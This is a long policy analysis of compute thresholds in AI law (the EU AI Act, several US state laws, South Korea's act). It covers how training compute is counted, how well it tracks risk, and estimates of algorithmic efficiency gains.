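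Compute thresholds have also appeared in federal proposals and rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published an export rule that would have required a licence to send certain unreleased model parameters abroad if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill uses the same figure to define which systems would have to go through a federal evaluation programme before deployment.

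### Compute combined with revenue

The three state laws replaced SB 1047's condition about a model's cost with one about a company's revenue. Revenue is easier to establish because companies have to calculate it anyway, whereas a training run has no single price, especially if the developer owns its chips. The revenue condition also serves the criterion that burdens should be proportionate to means, because a start-up does not have to write a safety framework or, in Illinois, pay for an audit. The laws count affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its model through a small subsidiary.

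However, revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion from investors but earned only $50 million last year, and it trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, renting the chips would cost about $350 million, so the company can afford a safety framework. It is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low for it to count as a large one. It has to tell the public which languages its model supports, but it doesn't have to publish how it assesses the risk of catastrophe. New York's civil penalties for breaking the main duties also apply only to large frontier developers. Under the AI Act, the same start-up would have all the duties for models with systemic risk.

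Revenue also makes the law a little harder to describe. The Illinois act counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates toward its $500 million threshold, but the Daily Herald wrote that the act covers models that generate more than that amount. The threshold uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer's duties can grow on 1 January even if its model hasn't changed. Illinois softens this by giving newly large developers at least 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

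The revenue test does less harm because it applies only to the second tier. If revenue decided whether the law applied at all, a well-funded start-up with little revenue would have no duties, and the state might never learn of a serious incident involving its model.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the enforcement decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of requirements: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance duties for AI in sensitive fields. Compute matters for the safety requirements.

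Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT set the threshold at a cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP in its legislative notice for the decree. The ministry had considered foreign rules, including the American threshold. Operators of these "high-performance" systems may have to adopt a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report on what they have done. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the drafts that accompanied the decree as covering systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated". Such a provision would give Korea a power similar to the EU's power to designate smaller models.

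The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly defines the Korean threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*, which is a speed rather than an amount of work. That speed is a million times the one at which the American executive order required companies to report a cluster, so the safety requirements would apply to nobody. The Stimson Center is right that one system can be both high-performance and high-impact and then has to satisfy two sets of rules. The compute threshold selects systems by how developers made them, while the high-impact category depends on where people use them. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for lacking this second kind of test.

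*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, called the country's compute threshold blunt and argued for oversight based on performance instead of process. That is a fair criticism of duties that mainly produce documents. But a regulator that wanted to check performance would still have to decide whose systems to check, and a compute threshold can help with that. A threshold may also cover no models at first. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no domestic or foreign model met the South Korean standard, although the government expected some to meet it soon. Such a threshold initially places no burden on developers and gives officials time to prepare, but they can't see whether the duties work until a model meets it.

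### The laws side by side

Pre-training the planned model with 800 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, the company would have to notify the Commission, but the American state laws and the Korean threshold would not apply. If post-training added another 30%, the model would be above every general threshold in the table.

| Law | Metric | Number | Added conditions | Consequence | Status |
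|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute, in floating-point operations | More than 10^25 | General-purpose models only; the provider may rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate smaller models | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, protection against theft | In force; the 2026 Omnibus left Article 51 unchanged |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training operations, integer or floating-point; peak speed for clusters | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for mainly biological data; 10^20 per second for clusters | None based on cost or revenue | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
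| California SB 1047 | Training operations and their cost | More than 10^26; a separate line at 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Compute cost above $100 million for the original training | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, limits on release | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Cumulative training operations, integer or floating-point | More than 10^26 | Foundation models only; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
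| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | More than 10^26 | As in California, plus a link to New York and an exemption for academic research | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
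| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute, in floating-point operations | At least 10^26, according to the ministry's notice for the decree | Drafts also mention systems "otherwise designated" | Risk management, user protection and reporting | In force since 22 January 2026 |

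## Which computation counts toward the total?

A developer can apply the 10^26 threshold in the American and Korean laws only after deciding which operations to count. The 800-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training. Its developer may also have used another model to write some of the training text, trained the new model further on its own attempts at problems, discarded part of the run and built several trial versions. If a law doesn't specify which of these steps count, the developer can't calculate a precise total to compare with the threshold.

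### The case for counting only pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the large pre-training run. They cited estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but gave three reasons for leaving later training out of the count. Scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there was no comparable evidence for a total that combined the stages. Fine-tuning also added too little compute to change the total much. Finally, developers fine-tune the same model many times, often after a different company has built it, and each version would need a new count. Heim and Koessler would instead account for post-training gains when setting the threshold.

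They also thought the exact counting method was not critical, because pre-training compute was growing about fourfold each year. If post-training uses r times as much compute as pre-training, a count that ignores it is too low by a factor of 1 + r. At fourfold annual growth, training compute increases by that factor in log(1 + r) / log 4 years.

| Post-training compute as a share of pre-training | Pre-training compute at which the full total reaches 10^26 | Time in which fourfold yearly growth covers the difference |
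|---|---|---|
| 1%, the usual share in 2024 | 9.9 × 10^25 | Under 3 days |
| 14%, the largest share Heim and Koessler knew of for a large model | 8.8 × 10^25 | About 5 weeks |
| 100%, a hypothetical case | 5.0 × 10^25 | 6 months |
| 200%, the share for one small robotics model | 3.3 × 10^25 | About 9½ months |

The argument for counting only pre-training compute holds when post-training's share is as small as was usual in 2024. Leaving post-training out then causes an error equal to three days of compute growth, which is too small to justify a page of legal definitions. But if a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, a pre-training count misses half the total.

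The shift towards post-training that Bengio and colleagues report weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because a little compute can produce a large improvement, as the estimate of 5 to 20 times shows. The second reason still holds for developers whose post-training share is near 1%, but a regulator that counts only pre-training could not tell which developers those are.

The other two reasons are also somewhat weaker than they were. Heim and Koessler themselves warned that pre-training might become less decisive for a model's final abilities, and scaling laws for pre-training would then describe less of what a regulator cares about. The third reason mainly concerns other companies that adapt a finished model. A law can count all the computation the original developer uses and set a separate rule for those companies.

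A policy that counts only pre-training must also define where pre-training ends. The European Commission describes pre-training by its purpose, as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. A developer close to a threshold could end that run early and label training on the last trillion tokens as fine-tuning, so that the compute used for it wouldn't count.

### How reinforcement learning adds to the count

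In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and a training step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes one forward pass per token, or about two operations per parameter. Training on it takes the usual six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on every attempt, each token therefore takes about eight operations per parameter.

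Developers may also generate many attempts and train on only a few. If a developer generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, the total is 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter. A law that counted only the training step would include 6 of those 26. Whether a law counts generated text can therefore affect the total more than whether it counts reinforcement learning.

### What the European Commission includes

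The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address most of these questions. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

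For the presumption in Article 51, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly updates the parameters, so fine-tuning counts. Compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model) also counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

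The European Commission's lists have no separate entry for reinforcement learning. The computation for its training steps clearly counts. Generating the model's attempts at tasks probably counts too, since the attempts are text generated for training. A developer may leave out the computation used to train a reward model, which scores the attempts. Whether running the reward model counts is unclear from the lists, but under the general principle it probably does.

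Developers may also leave out:

- tests that only diagnose the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one is distilled
- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access.

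The last exemption exists because public synthetic data can be impossible to distinguish from other public data. But it applies no matter who published the data. A developer could generate a dataset, publish it, and subtract the compute used to generate it from the total, though competitors could then use the dataset too.

There is a similar gap for abandoned work. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best. All five count by the reasoning about the 100 samples, because the developer needed them to find the best one. The developer could reply that the other four were exploratory research and contributed only lessons. The total is five times as large if all five versions count as it is if only the released one does.

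If a developer starts from an existing model's parameters, or merges the parameters of several models, the European Commission counts the compute used to train those earlier models. If the new model instead learns from an existing model's outputs, which is called distillation, the developer counts the compute used to generate those outputs, unless they are public, but not the compute used to train the existing model. Distillation therefore gives a lower total than reusing parameters, even when both pass on much the same abilities.

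### A narrower count for small models

The European Commission uses a second threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Only compute that directly updates the parameters counts toward this threshold, so small developers don't have to include the compute used to generate synthetic data. The same model can therefore have a different total for each of the law's two thresholds.

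The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The European Commission explains the change in a footnote. Its earlier examples included models below 10^23 that academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. A typical model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data uses about 10^23.

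The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose because it can do only one task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still covered if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

### Two ways to estimate

Developers may estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's architecture, for example with 6ND. One of the European Commission's own examples shows how much the hardware method can depend on an assumption. An image model with a billion parameters took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. Assuming a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the calculation is:

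200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

At the 41% utilisation that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the model's total would be 8.9 × 10^22, below the threshold. The architecture method avoids this problem because it does not depend on how busy the chips were.

Under both methods, all operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using lower-precision numbers. Both methods also exclude recomputation. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass, so the hardware performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Anyone who works from measured chip activity has to subtract the repeated operations.

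The permitted error of 30% is a share of the provider's estimate, so a provider that estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP may actually use 10^25 and still be within the margin. The European Commission limits this problem by asking providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. Further training by the same provider after release counts toward that total, so a model can cross 10^25 FLOP when it is already on the market.

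### The one-third rule

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

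For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train all its parameters on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Very few companies would do that. If the modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train Llama on only 1.4 trillion more tokens. The law can therefore cover more of a model's modifiers when the original developer keeps the total secret.

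A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model meets the criterion must notify the European Commission and take on the duties for such models. Its documentation has to cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls it primarily forward-looking.

The rule spares small companies much work, but it measures changes in capability poorly. If post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, a modification that uses well under a third of the original compute can still change the model substantially. The rule also applies to each modifier separately, so two companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn without either exceeding the threshold.

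### Seven principles against creative accounting

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) expect developers to move work into whatever steps are not counted. They propose seven principles to prevent this without discouraging safety work, but do not endorse any particular law or threshold.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Difficulty that remains |
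|---|---|---|
| Count all the costs and compute a developer spends on the project | Moving work into steps that a narrow count omits | Basic research can serve several models at once |
| Exclude existing open resources | Tracing the history of public models and data is often impossible | Developers could release their own unfinished models to exempt them |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Safety work would bring a developer closer to the threshold | Developers may present other work as safety work |
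| Allow reasonable estimates | Exact figures are sometimes unobtainable, as when a developer queries another company's model | Developers can choose low estimates |
| Require itemised reports that outsiders can audit | Unexplained estimates and exemptions | Someone has to do the auditing |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Exchanging one for the other to stay below a single threshold | Developers must keep two accounts |
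| Update thresholds and counting rules regularly | Old rules fail to fit new methods | Developers have to follow frequent changes |

The first principle is much broader than the industry's proposal, the counting guidance published in 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Heim and Koessler recommended that guidance, but Casper and colleagues object that it counts only end-to-end training and leaves out recomputation and discarded branches of development. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, as a warning. Its developer reported direct costs below $6 million, but they write that this figure did not include the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which DeepSeek-V3 had been distilled.

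Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer should still have to count an open resource if it released that resource itself within, for example, six months before the new project began. This exception would largely close the gap in the Commission's treatment of public synthetic data. A developer could avoid the rule by waiting seven months, but the delay would be a disadvantage in a fast-moving field.

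The exemption for safety work addresses an incentive that the Commission's guidelines create. The guidelines count training a model to refuse criminal requests because it changes the model's parameters. A developer at 9.98 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore stay below 10^25 by cutting such training short. Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the developer's report justifies the claim that the work reduces risk without making the model more capable. This is hard to judge because training that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful.

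California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could have avoided coverage by keeping either figure low. With the separate thresholds of the sixth principle, it would have to keep both low. The difference matters because machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none.

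### One model, three totals

Suppose the company with the 800-billion-parameter model keeps complete records. It trained a 400-billion-parameter parent model on 15 trillion tokens and never released it. The parent model generated 5 trillion tokens of text, and the company kept 1 trillion for pre-training the new model. Halfway through pre-training, the company went back to a saved copy and discarded the work on 1.5 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the new model generated 3 trillion tokens of attempts and was trained on 1 trillion of them. These amounts and those for the smaller items are invented. All figures below are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold of 10^26 is 100.

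| Item | Pre-training only | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed pre-training run | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Generating synthetic data | – | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, including all attempts | – | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Training to refuse criminal requests | – | 0.5 | exempt |
| Discarded part of pre-training | – | disputed (7.2) | 7.2 |
| Trial versions of the model | – | – | 5 |
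| Training the reward model | – | – | 1 |
| Training the parent model | – | – | 36 |
| **Total** | **80** | **94.1, or 101.3 with the disputed item** | **142.8** |

The model is 20% below the threshold on the narrowest count and 43% above it on the broadest. Under the Commission's method, the result depends on whether the discarded work contributed to the model's capabilities or only informed the engineers. This wouldn't matter under the AI Act itself, since every total is far above 10^25, but it would matter in a jurisdiction that combined the Commission's method with a threshold of 10^26. California's SB 53 adds later training to the original run, but that alone doesn't settle whether the parent model or the discarded work belongs in the total.

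Legislators could partly compensate for a narrow count by lowering the threshold. For this company, 10^26 on the broadest count corresponds to about 5.6 × 10^25 of pre-training. But a company that does almost nothing besides pre-training has nearly the same total under all three rules, so the lower threshold would cover it at little more than half the compute that the original threshold requires.

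## How well does training compute track risk?

An accurate count of training compute is useful to a regulator only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that they do, because more compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these correlations is perfect.

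If training compute affects risk through loss and then capability, its correlation with each successive quantity is weaker. Suppose, using invented figures, that the correlation has a strength of 0.95 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.5 between capability and risk. If the relationships are linear and each quantity affects only the next one, the correlation between compute and risk is the product of the three, 0.38, and compute explains only about 14% of the variation in risk.

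### From compute to harm

The link between compute and loss is the firmest, because scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude for a given design and training method. But Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, since each data point requires a training run. Small errors also grow when someone extrapolates over several orders of magnitude, as legislation meant to last for years requires.

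The link between loss and capability is looser. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a regulator cares about a few abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. According to Hooker, the ability to write code has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been far more erratic. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though Heim and Koessler note that further scaling reversed some of these declines.

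Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that completes each step 80% of the time finishes the task in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes in 60% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. Someone who measured only finished tasks would see a jump even though the model had improved steadily at each step. Tracking the steps would have given some warning, but Heim and Koessler consider finding the right quantity to track a hard problem in itself.

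The link between capability and risk is the weakest. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are, how well society can withstand attacks and failures, and whether the model helps defenders more than attackers. Greater capability can reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, although people will also rely on it more. Heim and Koessler write that there is not enough data to tell which effect is larger. Hooker gives the example of two models that use the same compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them as equally risky.

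### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

In her essay, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concludes that compute thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Her main argument is that compute is only one of several things that improve models. Developers can remove duplicates and poor text from the training data, so that a model learns as much from fewer tokens. After pre-training, they can teach it to follow instructions, reason in steps or look things up. A new architecture can also change how much performance a model gets from each operation, as happened after 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

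As evidence, Hooker lists small models that outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 27B and Command R 35B all outperform Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

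These examples compare models by parameter count, while the laws set thresholds in operations. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training one with 180 billion parameters on 670 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used just as much compute. The leaderboard has the same weakness, because developers can use more compute on a 13-billion-parameter model by training it on more text. Hooker's examples are good evidence against a parameter threshold but weaker evidence against a compute threshold.

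Her second argument is that if nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, nobody can give a scientific reason for setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. She finds that none of the policies tried to give one. This is a serious objection to a cap, but it matters less for a trigger, since one purpose of a trigger is to find out what large models can do.

Hooker also objects that FLOP describes a single model, whereas many products combine several models or give one model access to tools. The combined system can be more dangerous than any of its parts, and the laws she examined don't specify whether to add up the compute. Compute needs also differ between fields. A model that covers more languages needs more compute, so a single threshold may penalise developers for serving more people.

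Separate thresholds for each field can also track risk poorly. The biological model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences by a factor of six, without seeming clearly riskier than earlier models. Galactica-120B can work with biological sequences but would probably have avoided that threshold because they were not its main training data.

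She also objects that thresholds miss present harms. When she wrote in July 2024, she knew of no deployed model that met the executive order's criterion, yet much smaller models already produced toxic text and leaked private data from their training sets. However, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A threshold is useless for sorting models when none reach it, but it also doesn't narrow them down very much when 165 exceed it.

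Hooker argues that fixed thresholds suit stable quantities, such as birth weight, but that the relationship between compute and performance is highly unstable. She would instead examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the same case to policymakers. It adds that thresholds work in medicine and aviation because what they measure is clearly and directly linked to harm. It also warns that developers may adjust their models to stay below a compute threshold instead of reducing risks.

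Cohere developed Command R and Aya 23, two of the small models that win in Hooker's comparisons, so it has a commercial reason to stress that efficient models can match larger ones. Its interest in the law itself is less obvious. A model the size of Command R would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on 48 trillion tokens, so a compute threshold would spare Cohere duties that a test of capabilities might impose.

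### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that compute, as a first filter, only has to select models for testing, not measure their risk. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, makes a similar argument. Until then, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first. Testing every model instead would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, which many start-ups could not afford.

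This answers much of Hooker's case. A filter can rank models badly and still work, as long as all the dangerous ones are above the threshold. If one developer needs five times as much compute as another to train an equally capable model, the difference doesn't matter if both models exceed the threshold.

The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because they don't trigger the tests. The Commission can still designate such a model if someone notices it, but the American state laws have no similar provision.

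The reply also mainly concerns the *first* model to acquire a dangerous ability. Transformer explicitly leaves aside what should happen later, when smaller models acquire the same ability. How soon that happens depends largely on how quickly algorithms improve.

### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Estimates of progress in algorithmic efficiency range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and the threshold is 10^25. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of g each year, developers can train an equally capable model below the threshold after log 10 / log g years. That is about two years at threefold progress and less than seven months at sixtyfold.

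Ho and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known low estimate. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of prices found about threefold. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price study's is based on the cost of running models, not training them.

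*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores that combine several benchmarks. Its main method relates a model's capability to its training compute by a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. With logarithms to base 10, if b rises by d in a year, developers can reach the same capability with 10^(d/k) times less compute. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it can change the result a lot, and the researchers estimated it from only 12 models in Meta's Llama families. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. They also looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. This gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but they consider this method "quite unreliable".

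The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he recorded the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a level fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by almost 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most. After considering other evidence, he estimates about 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

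Scher's figure is high partly because it measures catch-up, or how quickly anyone can reproduce an existing level of capability with less compute. A follower can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its outputs. The first model to reach a level may also have been trained inefficiently. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as xAI's Grok 3 about a week later with much less estimated compute, and Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

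Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for most of the result. When Scher left both out, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that newer models often use more compute on each answer, but he agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up.

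*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer methods by training models with each. Its most important comparison is between the transformer and the LSTM, an older type of network for processing text. As reported in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this growth to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a factor of 352.

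If the developers with the most compute gain the most from new methods, compute and capability are more closely connected at any one time than the efficiency figures suggest. But the experiments behind this claim used at most 10^18 FLOP, so it relies on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at large scale much lower, at 10 to 50 times.

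| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it measures | Time for an ability to go from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | About 2.2-fold, at 10^23 FLOP | Mainly architecture and training methods | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | Capability not explained by compute | 15 months |
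| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | All training, including post-training | 1 year |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | About 60-fold | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Under 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold around its best guess. It calls the evidence shoddy and argues that much of the improvement probably comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

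The catch-up figures are the most relevant to a threshold because they indicate how soon somebody could build an equally capable model with compute below it. A careful regulator would probably plan for the compute needed to match a given capability to fall about tenfold a year, and prepare for a faster fall. At that rate, and at Heim and Koessler's rental price, a capability that takes $7 million of compute this year would take $700,000 next year, even if chips get no cheaper. Meanwhile, the most advanced developers tend to put their efficiency savings into more capable models, so they can stay far above the threshold while their followers drop below it.

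### More computation after training

Models can also improve without further training, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A commenter on Scher's analysis noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests was equal to the gain from using about ten times more training compute.

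Another method is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the same problem many times and someone, or a program, picks out a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and may never solve some problems. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can recognise success. An attacker can run a program to see whether it breaks into a test computer, but can't easily check the design of a biological weapon.

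The extra computation is tiny compared with training. The 800-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. At two operations per parameter per token, a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/500,000 as much. The financial cost can also be small. Scher cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 per success.

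Transformer suggested that lawmakers could respond by counting reinforcement learning, or even inference, toward the threshold. Reinforcement learning fits easily into a compute threshold, but inference does not, because total inference compute depends mainly on how many people use a model. A harmless but popular chatbot would soon exceed any threshold, while a single attacker's thousand attempts would not noticeably change the total.

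*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers what happens to regulation if pre-training stops being the main source of progress. The "pretraining frontier" is the highest capability that developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone, given the available data, chips and energy. Caputo expects more companies to compete at the forefront beyond that point, using a wider variety of methods, so regulators could no longer rely on knowing the few companies that matter. He recommends more transparency, and monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms as well as training.

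Part of Caputo's evidence was that companies were running short of text. He cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the world's total stock, and about 15 trillion for the training data of leading models. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training on the whole stock would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 270 times the American threshold. The supply of text alone would so leave a lot of room for scaling, although much of that text may not be good enough to use. His broader point is better supported by the shift towards post-training and inference that Bengio and colleagues report.

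Caputo also feared that the AI Act's threshold would miss reasoning models unless "cumulative compute" was interpreted quite broadly. The Commission's guidelines have since adopted a broad interpretation for training, but they still don't count the compute from people using the model after its release.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". He writes that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may require only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. This hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, and it is ten times the gain that Ho and Berg estimated. Ansari still considers thresholds necessary as a first screen, but insufficient on their own, so he would add oversight of how people use models after training.

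A compute threshold that triggers testing can account for much of what a model gains from computation after training, if the tests allow plenty of reasoning time and many attempts. A cap limits only training compute, so later computation can undo part of its effect.

### Distillation and open models

Distillation also makes training compute a worse proxy for risk. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A regulator who looked only at the student's training compute would greatly underestimate its capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to stay below regulatory thresholds.

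But distillation requires a teacher model, and Epoch AI points out that it lets developers reach existing capabilities more cheaply, not higher ones. So if a distilled model has a dangerous ability, a larger predecessor usually had it first, and a threshold could have identified that predecessor. This warns the regulator but doesn't necessarily give it authority over the smaller model. The teacher's developer can also make copying harder by restricting access, unless it has already published the parameters.

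Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have stayed close behind the leading models. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release in March 2023. Training such a model, even on 15 trillion tokens, would take only about a fourteenth of the compute at which the AI Act's threshold is set. This suggests that the lag can be short, although matching GPT-4 on a few benchmarks doesn't mean matching it in everything.

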